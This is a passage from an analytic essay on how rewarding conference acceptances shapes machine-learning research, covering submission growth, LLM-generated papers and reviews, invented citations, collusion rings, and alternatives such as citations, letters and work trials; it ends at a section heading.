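Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, combined the choices of authors and reviewers in one model. Authors can either aim for acceptance or explore, which means accepting more uncertainty about recognition in pursuit of a contribution. Reviewers can either check a paper's claims carefully or judge by shortcuts, such as a familiar structure or a polished appearance. Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that use shortcuts. Aiming for acceptance pays better than exploring by

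α + βy

and shortcuts pay reviewers better than careful checking by

γ + κx

If either amount is negative, the other choice pays better. People gradually move to whatever pays better.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an acceptance is worth 1 and aiming for it saves 0.1 in work. Careful reviewers accept exploratory papers 30 percentage points more often than papers aimed at acceptance, while reviewers who use shortcuts accept exploratory papers 20 points less often. The net gain from aiming for acceptance is then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 when every review is careful, which is α, and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 when every reviewer uses shortcuts. The difference between the two, 0.5, is β. For reviewers, suppose γ is −0.3, because careful checking is satisfying and the workload is light when every author explores, and κ is 0.5, because authors who aim for acceptance submit more papers and so increase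 the time that shortcuts save.

Each group has a threshold at which its two choices pay equally:

y* = −α/β = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4

x* = −γ/κ = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

Authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews use shortcuts, and reviewers do better by using shortcuts once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance.

If 20% of authors aim for acceptance and 20% of reviewers take shortcuts, the payoffs of these habits are −0.1 and −0.2, and both habits decline until nearly everyone explores and checks carefully. If both shares are 80%, the payoffs are 0.2 and 0.1, and both habits spread until nearly everyone has them. The rules and rewards are the same in both communities. In the bad one, an author who starts to explore faces reviewers who don't recognise the work, and a reviewer who starts to check carefully has a pile of papers to get through and gets little for it. Neither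 gains by changing alone, even if both would prefer the good community. Good habits persist in the good community for the same reason.

When one share is above its threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on which crosses its threshold first. With these numbers, and if authors and reviewers adapt at the same speed, the community recovers when the two shares add up to less than 100% and gets worse when they add up to more. For example, if 70% of authors aim for acceptance, the community recovers if 20% of reviews use shortcuts but gets worse if 40% do. A temporary reform, such as paying reviewers for careful work, can therefore have a permanent effect if it lasts until the sum falls below 100%. If it ends sooner, the old habits return.

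Counting papers wouldn't reveal which state a field is in. In an example by Liu and colleagues, both communities accept 65% of submissions, but the accepted work in the bad community is worth 40% less. When they assumed instead that papers written for acceptance are more valuable, the community that takes shortcuts came out ahead. The model shows that a habit can sustain itself, but researchers would still have to find out whether the habit is harmful.

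Making papers easier to write can remove the incentive to do exploratory research. When Liu and colleagues let authors who aim for acceptance submit two papers for each exploratory one, aiming for acceptance was rewarded more even if every review was careful. Language models may be having this effect now, though they could also make careful checking easier, which would counteract it.

Nobody has measured any of the four numbers, and the sign of α matters most. The good state exists only if careful reviewers favour exploratory work enough to make up for the extra effort it takes. Huang found that ICLR's ratings had no relation to how far papers changed the direction of research, which is some reason to doubt that they do, although those ratings came from a mixture of careful and careless reviewers. If careful reviewers have no preference, α is positive, authors always do better by aiming for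 acceptance, and more careful reviewing alone won't bring exploration back.

The model also doesn't limit how many papers a conference accepts. When Liu and colleagues added a limit, a community that started near the good state ended with careful reviews, but about a quarter of its authors were aiming for acceptance.

### When the count becomes the goal

The economic models assume that people know what they want and that the reward pulls them away from it. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how the goals themselves could change. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate her decisions. Nguyen's examples include people who take up exercise for their health and end up caring about the step count on a fitness tracker, and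 academics who come to care about citation rates.

A doctoral student might begin by wanting to understand why neural networks learn what they do. After three years of deadlines, she might consider a year good if three of her papers were accepted. An employer who applied Goodhart's law would say that the count no longer measures her understanding, but she might not notice a problem because the count is now what she wants. Raffel wrote that he had learned not to treat a rejection as a judgment of his worth, or even of the paper, but that his junior co-authors had not.

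Nguyen thinks part of the appeal of a number is its clarity. People can see from it whether they are doing well, compare it with other people's, and defend it to a committee. But institutions design their measures to work for everyone, so the measures leave out whatever is particular to each person. Somebody who adopts such a measure gives up the chance to adjust her values as she learns what she cares about.

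If Nguyen is right, removing the reward for acceptances would change less than the economic models predict, at least at first, because researchers would still want them. But his account is a philosophical argument with examples, and it is hard to tell a student who has adopted the count as her own goal from one who pursues it because she needs a job. Looking at tenured professors doesn't settle the question. Their own jobs no longer depend on the next acceptance, but their students still need papers to get jobs, so even a professor who cares nothing for the count has a reason to keep adding to it. Even when researchers have adopted the count, a simple goal can be useful, since a deadline makes people finish things.

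## What harm to research has been observed?

If the theories are right, rewarding acceptances should produce too many papers, more careless or dishonest conduct, and too many safe projects. There is some evidence of each in machine learning. Showing that the reward caused these problems is much harder, because the field was growing quickly at the same time and people had begun using AI tools to write papers.

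### Submissions and the cost of reviewing them

Arbuzov and colleagues counted the papers with public first-round ratings at five ICLR conferences and estimated how long the first-round reviewing took, assuming three hours per review and 2,000 working hours a year. Their estimate for 2027 was 188 working years.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Growth on previous year | First-round reviews | Working years |
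|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | | about 18,000 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 44% | about 27,000 | 40 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64% | about 46,000 | 69 |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 65% | about 73,000 | 110 |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 115% | 125,048 | 188 |

The number of papers at ICLR was already rising steeply from 2023 to 2025. If that trend had continued, ICLR 2027 would have had about 26,400 papers, but it had about 14,000 more.

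Other counts are higher, mostly because they include papers that nobody reviewed. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* lists 19,814 papers, including 907 that the chairs desk-rejected. Subtracting those leaves 18,907, close to the 18,791 in the table.

The gap for 2027 is much bigger. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, posted in October that ICLR had received 60,000 submissions. The data from early November contain only 42,632, made up of 40,458 reviewed papers, 1,682 desk rejections and 492 withdrawals, which leaves more than 17,000 unexplained. Conferences usually ask authors to register an abstract some days before the full paper is due, so my guess is that many of these may be registrations that never became papers. Hiemstra's post also shows a table that seems to list 55,972 submissions for 2026, but this is almost certainly the running total since 2013, because ICLR received fewer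 than 20,000 in 2026 alone.

The estimate of 188 working years depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes three hours. An earlier paper by Arbuzov and colleagues used two hours, which would reduce the total to 125 years. That paper estimated 92 years for reviewing 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, which would rise to 138 at three hours per review. Neither figure includes the area chairs' work.

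The load on each person is more modest. ICLR reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for 2026, an average of 4.2 each, or about 13 hours of work if a review takes three hours. That time isn't wasted if authors learn something from the comments. But authors withdrew a quarter of the papers that ICLR reviewed in 2025, mostly ones with low ratings, and anyone who sent the same paper to another conference took up the time of a second set of reviewers.

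The number of papers with an average first-round rating of 6 or more rose from about 1,000 in 2023 to about 1,500 in 2025, but their share fell from 21% to 13% because the number of lower-rated papers grew by about 6,000. This may benefit people who read only the best papers, but it is worse for reviewers, who have to read all of them.

### More people, or more papers each?

Nuo Chen, Moming Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Current AI Conference Model Is Unsustainable!* that publication rates per author in AI had more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. Submissions to NeurIPS rose about 13-fold between 2014 and 2025. If each person's output roughly doubled, the number of people must have grown about sixfold, so most of the growth came from new researchers.

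Even the doubling may not mean that people do more work. Three students who write one paper each will have three papers each if they put all their names on every paper. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, examined the records of more than 40,000 researchers across the sciences. Recent generations had published more papers early in their careers, but with more co-authors. The increase disappeared when Fanelli and Larivière divided each paper among its authors or counted only first-author papers.

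That is good evidence that pressure to publish has not made scientists in general write more. But their data end in 2013, before the machine learning boom, so we can't tell from them whether the same is true at ICLR.

Few authors submit papers in bulk. According to ICLR, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its 2026 conference. Many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the conference's average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted.

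### Is the reward the cause of the flood?

ICLR's program chairs gave several reasons for the growth. They wrote that much of it came before AI tools were good enough to matter, because the field was attracting people. AI has since made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper, even for people who can't check its claims. The chairs also wrote that competition for jobs pushes both newcomers and established researchers to use these tools to publish more. The chairs are well informed, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed.

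The timing of the latest jump in submissions favours AI tools as the explanation. The number of papers reviewed at ICLR more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but employers probably did not come to value an acceptance twice as much in that time. Reiter reported a similar jump in ACL's reviewing system, from 8,000 submissions in one cycle of 2025 to 17,000 in the same cycle of 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues note that their own data do not test whether AI tools explain the increase.

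Preprints, which need no acceptance, have also grown fast. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, a newsletter on AI and science, reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review, received roughly 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and 40,400 in September 2026. Torres also reports that arXiv's AI category grew about sixfold in the last two years. The number of reviewed papers at ICLR grew 3.5-fold over its last two conferences. If the wish for acceptances were the main cause of the growth, ICLR would probably have grown faster than arXiv. The comparison is rough, because many preprints are also conference submissions, and a preprint can help a CV too. Submissions to arXiv kept growing after it limited how many each person could make. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the October total at 42,000.

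Papers written mostly by AI explain only part of the earlier growth. daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, says that a detector found 9% of ICLR 2026 manuscripts to be more than half AI-generated. That is about 1,750 papers, while the conference had grown by about 7,400 papers. Even if none of them would have existed without AI, the 1,750 account for less than a quarter of the growth. AI can also speed up coding and experiments without leaving a trace in the text, so its full contribution could be much larger.

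The share is higher for papers that need no experiments. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 969 position papers, which argue for a view, and it flagged every passage in 273 of them (28.2%). NeurIPS warned that this result indicates substantial use of AI throughout a paper, not that AI wrote every word.

The most plausible explanation is that AI made papers less work to write, and competition for jobs led researchers to use the effort saved to write more papers instead of better ones. If so, the reward is part of the cause, but no study has measured how large a part. Researchers in China increased their presence at the conferences on the official lists but barely at the others, which is the best hint that rewards influence submissions.

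### Invented citations

Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company GPTZero had checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found invented citations in at least 53. Some of the citations had made-up titles and authors, including a "John Smith" and a "Jane Doe". Others cited real papers but added extra authors. At least three reviewers had read each accepted paper that contained these citations.

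This evidence is strong but limited. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, and GPTZero's staff verified each case by hand. However, the company sells the software that found the cases, and ICLR has hired it to check submissions. There is also no earlier year to compare the results with. When ICLR ran its own search in 2026, automatic checking raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper.

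The harm to research is less clear. The NeurIPS board replied that 1.1% of papers had incorrect references and that this did not necessarily invalidate their content, since an author might have asked a language model only to format a citation. That is a fair point about any single paper, but incorrect references mislead reviewers and readers who trust the reference list to show that the authors know earlier work. GPTZero also thought that about half of the 53 papers had relied heavily on AI.

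Language models are the direct cause of the invented references. Haste to meet a deadline may be an indirect cause, but the evidence doesn't show why the authors failed to check. The desire for acceptance now also gives authors a good reason to look up every citation, because under the policy in ICLR (2025), invented references breach the conference's code of ethics and lead to desk rejection.

### Careless reviews

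According to the same summary of the *Nature* report, AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 entirely. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that assigned reviewers, some of them at random, to one of two policies. One policy banned language models and the other allowed limited help from them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted to using one in ways that were still forbidden.

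The policy on AI use made almost no difference to ratings, reviewers' confidence or which papers ICML accepted. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is the best evidence that AI help has not measurably harmed decisions, but it comes from comparing policies, not reviews written with and without AI. If many reviewers in both groups ignored their instructions, the groups behaved more alike than they would have if everyone had complied. Also, fewer than one in ten of the 17,000 reviewers answered the survey.

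Reviewers don't gain an acceptance by reviewing, so rewarding acceptances can affect them only indirectly, by increasing the number of papers to review and making time spent on their own work more valuable.

### Reviewers who favour papers that cite them

*Cite-seeing and Reviewing* found that reviewers gave higher scores to papers that cited them. The study compared two ratings of the same paper, one by a reviewer the paper cited and one by a reviewer it did not, so differences in quality between papers could not explain the gap. The researchers also adjusted for the reviewers' expertise, their seniority and how much they had wanted to review the paper.

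| Conference and method | Papers | Extra rating from a cited reviewer | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and Computation 2021, regression | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, regression | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched reviewers | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

An extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by an average of 11% of all submissions. The 0.16 points for ICML therefore moves a paper about 1.8%, or some 90 places out of nearly 5,000, which matters to hardly any papers except those near the acceptance threshold.

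The bias is probably real, since it appears at both conferences and with both methods. A reviewer whose work a paper builds on may favor it because they think this line of research is important, rather than out of vanity, and none of the adjustments would remove the effect of that belief.

The study doesn't show that authors exploit the bias. It cites a survey in which over 40% of authors in several disciplines said they would add unnecessary citations for a journal known to ask for them, which suggests that some would exploit the bias. But authors at a double-blind conference have to guess who will review their papers, and adding unnecessary citations for every likely reviewer would take up space and look odd.

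### Collusion

In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), the computer scientist Michael Littman described how these rings work. Members tell one another the titles of their submissions, hide their connections, bid to review one another's papers and give them high ratings. The article establishes that rings exist but does not estimate how many there are.

Collusion rings are hard to detect, so a conference that finds few may still have many. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Steven Jecmen, Nihar Shah and colleagues (2024) added artificial rings to two realistic sets of bids. In one set, undetected colluders could get assigned up to 30% of the papers by other members of their ring. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no detection method tested produced a group that overlapped the real ring by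 more than 31%.

An accident in the middle of ICLR 2026's discussion period let somebody extract and publish the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment began immediately, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. ICLR reset every rating to what it was before the authors replied and gave each paper a new area chair. It also banned the offenders who belonged to its community and rejected their papers. Many of the cases involved people outside that community, and ICLR gave no total.

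The reward for acceptance is a more convincing cause of rigged reviews than of the other harms, because nobody would risk a ban to get a paper accepted unless the acceptance was worth having. Rigging reviews is also the only one of these practices that directly gives one researcher's place to another.

### Safe and crowded topics

The models of risk predict that researchers who need publications will avoid bold projects. Huang's ICLR data showed no link between ratings and how far a paper changed its field's direction. This is consistent with the prediction, but the data don't cover projects that researchers chose not to attempt.

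In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos measured the variety of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Work involving companies was less varied than academic work and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Companies have their own reasons for preferring these methods, which also work very well, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for many researchers to concentrate on them. If pressure to publish were the main cause, one would expect academics, who depend most on publishing, to produce the less varied work.

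*Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) compared 241 subjects over several decades. When researchers in a subject published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and it was harder for new papers to become widely cited. Chu and Evans suggested that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know. This is a correlation across fields and years, but it is a plausible way for growth in submissions to hurt new ideas, whatever caused the growth and even if each paper is honest and competent.

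The evidence that rewards discourage risk is better in biomedicine. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied millions of abstracts. They found that papers connecting substances in new ways were more likely to become highly cited, but estimated that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

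*Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) came closer to testing cause and effect. It compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants, which are shorter and stricter. The Hughes group published nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations, and about a third more papers that were cited less than their own weaker earlier work. This pattern is consistent with greater risk-taking. But the institute also selects its scientists and gives them generous funding and prestige, and the study couldn't fully separate the effects of these from the effects of longer grants and tolerance for early failure.

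### Economics and its five journals

In economics, the top five journals play the role of the top conferences. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed people whom the 35 leading American departments hired between 1996 and 2010. Among economists with similar publications elsewhere, those with one article in the top five received tenure at a rate 90% higher than those with none. The rate was 260% higher for those with two articles and 370% higher for those with three.

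This is strong evidence that the reward is large, but not that the journals' decisions cause tenure, since the articles may simply be better. Heckman and Moktan partly tested this with citations and found that many articles in other journals were more influential than many in the top five. They argued that the system leads young economists to write for the tastes of a few editors and makes it harder for outsiders and new ideas to get in. This is reasonable, but they measured the reward much more thoroughly than the harm.

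Another study of economics and finance found less evidence of harm. *Networks and Productivity* (2014), by Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons, found that an editor's university colleagues published about twice as many papers in the journal during the editor's term. Those papers were cited more than other papers, so the editors seem to have used their connections to find good work.

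*Do Economists Swing for the Fences After Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) found that economists did not become bolder once they had tenure. Both the number of papers and the share that became highly cited peaked around tenure and fell for the next ten years, while the number of poorly cited papers rose. The pressure to publish seems to have produced better papers as well as more of them. Tenure probably didn't cause all of the fall, because universities give tenure to people who have just had a success, and few people repeat their best years. Still, if the pressure had been holding back bold ideas, some of them should have appeared after tenure.

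### Payment by the paper

Chinese universities used to pay researchers cash for publications. In *Publish or Impoverish* (2017), Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected the payment rules of 100 of these universities. By 2016, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author $43,783 on average, and the highest payment offered was $165,000. China's research output grew greatly in these years, but so did research budgets and the number of scientists.

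*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan, 2011) compared submissions to *Science* from 30 countries. Where countries had introduced cash bonuses, researchers submitted many more papers, but the journal did not publish more of them. Career rewards were associated with more published papers as well as more submissions. Machine learning mostly rewards conference acceptances through hiring and promotion, so if the pattern holds for conferences, these rewards may draw out better work than cash does. However, the study covers only one journal, and countries that adopt one kind of reward differ from the others in many ways.

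In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying for individual papers and to rely less on publication counts. The government had concluded that these incentives were doing harm, a judgment by well-placed officials rather than a measurement. Universities still use paper counts. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, an article about undergraduates who cannot slow down, reports on a "slow research" appeal started by Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor in Shenzhen. The appeal asked university teachers not to select graduate students by their number of papers. Public opinion turned sharply within a month of its publication.

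Australia tied part of universities' funding to their number of publications in the 1990s, and researchers still disagree about the effect. Linda Butler found in 2003 that output had risen most in low-impact journals, and her finding became the standard warning against funding research by publication count. Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström re-examined the case in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* (2017) and found that the impact of Australian research had risen along with its volume.

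### Worn-out measures

In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2019), Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin looked for Goodhart's law across science by analysing more than 120 million papers and over 2,600 research fields. They found that shorter papers and longer author lists had made publication counts less meaningful, as had longer reference lists and more self-citation for citation counts. Leading journals were also publishing many more papers, often by the same pool of authors. Fire and Guestrin concluded that the usual metrics were no longer good measures, and that citation counts could not fairly compare researchers in different fields or even within one department.

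The trends are well documented, and an employer who compares a CV from 2019 with one from 1989 should allow for them. They are weaker evidence for Goodhart's law, because several can be explained without it. Larger projects need more people, and online search makes it easier to find papers to cite. Showing that rewards made the measures less reliable requires comparing fields or countries that rewarded them heavily with others that did not, as Franzoni and colleagues did for *Science*.

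## Do other ways of judging researchers work better?

An employer who stopped counting acceptances would still have to choose between applicants, and other methods have faults too. Useful criteria for comparing the methods are reliability, validity, cost, ease of manipulation, and whether people without connections can do well.

### Citations and the h-index

Citations come from the people who use a paper rather than from three reviewers who read it once. The most popular way to summarize them is the *h-index*, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. It is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 12, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3.

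Hirsch argued in *Does the h-index have predictive power?* (2007) that his index predicted future achievement better than the number of papers, total citations or citations per paper. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, pointed out that the h-index can never fall, so a forecast of it is partly a forecast of what has already happened. They imagined scientists whose h-index grows by a random amount each year. If all of them are equally able, the share of the later differences between them that their present h-index explains is

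t / (t + Δt)

where t is the number of years since their first paper and Δt is how far ahead one looks. After ten years of publishing, the h-index "explains" 67% of the differences five years later, although nobody in this imaginary field is better than anybody else. When the researchers tried to predict the growth of the h-index in real careers, instead of its total, the forecasts were much worse.

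*The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013) also found that forecasts are worst for young researchers, whom employers most often have to judge. A graduate with two papers can't have an h-index above 2, even if one of them has 10,000 citations. Citation counts are slow too. In the ICML 2023 data, even among accepted papers that their authors had ranked first, the median had 8 citations after 16 months.

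For established researchers, the h-index has become less informative. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compared rankings by h-index and by scientific awards for the 1,000 most cited people in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the agreement fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. Longer author lists are probably a large part of the reason, since every co-author gets full credit for every citation. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations by its number of authors, the agreement in 2019 was 0.32. Both 2019 figures would probably be higher in a sample that included less successful people.

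Few researchers win awards, so a broader test is useful. In Britain's Research Excellence Framework, panels of experts grade papers from every university, and funding bodies use the results to allocate about £2 billion a year. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the grades of 87,739 articles with their citations, adjusted for field and year. The correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across subjects and was highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. In every subject, at least one of the 25 most cited articles missed the top grade.

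Citations work better for judging large groups than individuals, because luck averages out. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018) argued that evaluators should compare citations with expert grades for whole institutions, and found fairly good agreement in physics, clinical medicine and public health. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) found that in Italy, citation-based measures agreed with reviewers about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. But *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) defended testing the agreement on single papers when evaluators use citations to judge single papers. An employer is much closer to that case, since an applicant may have only three papers.

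Citations can also be bought. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed professors at the ten highest-ranked universities. Most considered citation counts when hiring or promoting, and over 60% of those took them from Google Scholar, a free search engine. The researchers also invented a scientist, used a language model to produce 20 papers under that name and bought 50 citations from a company for $300. An employer can catch crude fraud by checking a stricter database. For five real researchers with suspicious profiles, Scopus, which selects the journals it covers, lacked 96% of the citations from their best year. But it lacked 43% for similar researchers with ordinary profiles, so the check penalises honest people too.

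Reviewers can raise their own citation counts by asking authors to cite them. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, an analysis of more than 37,000 reviews at four journals, found that reviewers who made such requests were less likely to recommend acceptance. In later rounds of review, reviewers were more likely to recommend papers that cited them. Some of the requests must be fair, because editors choose reviewers who have worked on the topic.

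### When the venue beats the citation count

An employer who ignores venues and counts citations will still reward people for where they published. Traag (2019), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, compared citations of preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics, before and after journals published them. High-impact journals chose papers that were already likely to be cited, and publication there raised their citation rate further. By his model's estimate, which is very uncertain, a condensed matter paper with about 200 citations in *Nature* would have had fewer than 10 if it had remained a preprint.

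Judging a paper by its journal may be more accurate than judging it by its own citations. Most specialists reject this idea because a few papers get most of a journal's citations, so the journal's average describes few of its papers. Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, showed that this argument is incomplete, because uneven citations could reflect either large differences in the papers' value or luck among papers of similar value.

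Their example has 200 papers, of which 100 are valuable. Journal A publishes 80 of the valuable papers and 20 others, and journal B publishes the rest. If citations classify 90% of papers correctly, so that 90 of the valuable papers and 10 of the others are highly cited, choosing the 100 highly cited papers finds 90 valuable ones, while choosing everything in journal A finds 80. If citations classify only 70% correctly, choosing the highly cited papers finds 70 valuable ones, fewer than the 80 in journal A. Even then, citations show which journal is better, because A has 62 highly cited papers and B has 38.

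This works only if reviewers are reasonably accurate, each journal's papers are similar in value, and journals publish enough papers for luck in citations to average out. Waltman and Traag also simulated 2,000 papers in 20 journals. When peer review was perfect, the journal was a better guide to a paper's value than citations, however noisy the citations were. When review was very inaccurate, citations were always better. When review was moderately accurate, a score that weighted the journal 25% and citations 75% was better than citations alone, unless citations had almost no noise.

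In a mailing-list reply, Leydesdorff (2017) objected that a value for a group can fail to predict the individual case, and that the evaluator loses control because the method works in some cases and not in others. *Citation Statistics* (2009) had similarly argued that anyone who ranks two papers by their journals should ask how likely the ranking is to be wrong. These are good reasons to be cautious about judging a paper by its journal, but they apply equally to noisy citation counts. A more serious problem is how researchers respond to being measured. Waltman and Traag accepted that heavy use of journal averages had harmed science, and in the published version of *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* they expected similar harm from citation counts if those became as dominant.

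The British grades don't show whether an article's own citations or its journal's average citation rate is the more accurate measure. Across 27 broad fields, journals' average citation rates correlated with the grades at 0.11 to 0.43 (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022, *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?*), and articles' own citations at 0.06 to 0.45. The panels could see where each article had appeared, which probably raised the journals' correlations. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) found in *The Assessment of Science* that among biomedical papers with 90 to 110 citations, the share experts rated "exceptional" was about ten times as large in the highest-impact journals as in the lowest.

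The argument applies only partly to conferences. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 59% of accepted papers belonged in the top 32% by the standard that reviewers share. That standard correlates with citations at roughly 0.40, judging by the conference data. If both follow a normal distribution, about 49% of the most cited 32% of submissions would belong in the top 32% by the reviewers' standard. Acceptance does better in this comparison, but judging papers by the reviewers' own standard favours the committee. An employer who wants people whose work others will use should give citations more weight.

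The assumption that papers in the same venue are similar in quality also fits conferences badly. Waltman and Traag expected quality to vary more in larger journals. Their simulated journals published 100 papers each, while NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 in 2025. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) found papers with few citations and papers with many at every conference it examined, though luck could account for some of the difference. The venue is also no help in choosing between two applicants who both published at NeurIPS. It is most useful in the first year or two after a paper is published, before citations accumulate.

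### Reading the papers

Raffel proposes reading a researcher's papers and ignoring where they appeared, but one reader's judgment may be unreliable. In Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's data, two experts independently scored each of 716 biomedical papers and gave the same score 47% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance. Their scores correlated at 0.36, but at only 0.15 after allowing for the journal's impact, so part of their agreement may have come from knowing where the paper had appeared.

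Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki treated a score as a paper's merit plus an error. In the average of their estimates for these papers, the variance of the error is about 3.7 times that of the merit. One expert's score would then correlate with merit at √(1/4.7), or 0.46, and the average of three experts' scores at 0.67. A conference that accepts the top quarter of papers turns its reviewers' opinions into a yes or no, which lowers that correlation by about a quarter, to 0.49. So an employer would learn about as much about a paper from one expert's reading as from its acceptance. Using both would raise the correlation to roughly 0.6. The calculation borrows error rates from biomedicine and assumes normal distributions, but it suggests that reading papers is a good addition to counting acceptances, though a poor replacement if only one person reads.

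Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki concluded that the journal's impact factor might be the least bad measure available. In an accompanying editorial, *Expert Failure*, Eisen, MacCallum and Neylon (2013) disagreed with some of their interpretation and argued that a single objective measure of merit is unlikely to exist.

Unlike the experts in that study, an employer can also read several papers by the same person with a particular job in mind, and then ask the applicant why he chose the problem and which parts he did himself. That takes time. In the British exercise, just over 1,000 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work, with two experts for each piece, so the average expert had about 370 to grade in around a year. Thelwall and colleagues thought this left too little time for a detailed assessment.

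### Work trials

A work trial gives the applicant a piece of the job, such as reproducing a result or spending three months as an intern. The evidence on trials comes mostly from ordinary jobs. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that tests using samples of the work correlate with later job performance at about 0.33, well below an older estimate of 0.54. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, had a somewhat higher correlation of 0.42.

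For researchers the figure could be lower, because a short trial shows whether someone can code and analyse data but not whether they will choose a good problem and stay with it for two years. A long internship shows more about their judgment and persistence, but it requires a salary and a supervisor's time, and people who can't leave a job or move to another city for three months may have to turn it down. Trials are hard to fake, though, and an unknown applicant who gets one can do as well as anybody.

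### Letters of recommendation

The CRA memo of 1999 called letters from peers the "primary direct means" of assessing a researcher's impact, because they can establish what the candidate contributed and how much it mattered. For a paper with six authors, letters can show who did the work, which an acceptance does not. The memo recommended asking collaborators, competitors, industrial colleagues and users, and it criticised universities that refused letters from people outside academia. It acknowledged that these writers might be biased and described this as a drawback of collecting first-hand evidence.

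Recommendation letters may put women at a disadvantage. *Gender Differences in Recommendation Letters for Postdoctoral Fellowships in Geoscience* (Dutt, Pfaff and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,224 letters from 54 countries and found that women were only about half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter instead of a good one. The letters alone can't show whether the applicants were equally strong. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) studied 886 letters for chemistry and biochemistry jobs at one university and found that letters for men and women were mostly alike, although those for men used more words such as "outstanding". Neither study covers computing.

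The memo was about tenure decisions, where a candidate has years of work that strangers can judge. A doctoral student usually relies on a letter from her adviser, who benefits if she gets a good job and has little reason to mention her faults. Employers also give more weight to letters from people they know, so a student with an obscure adviser is at a disadvantage even if her letter is good.

### The doctoral university

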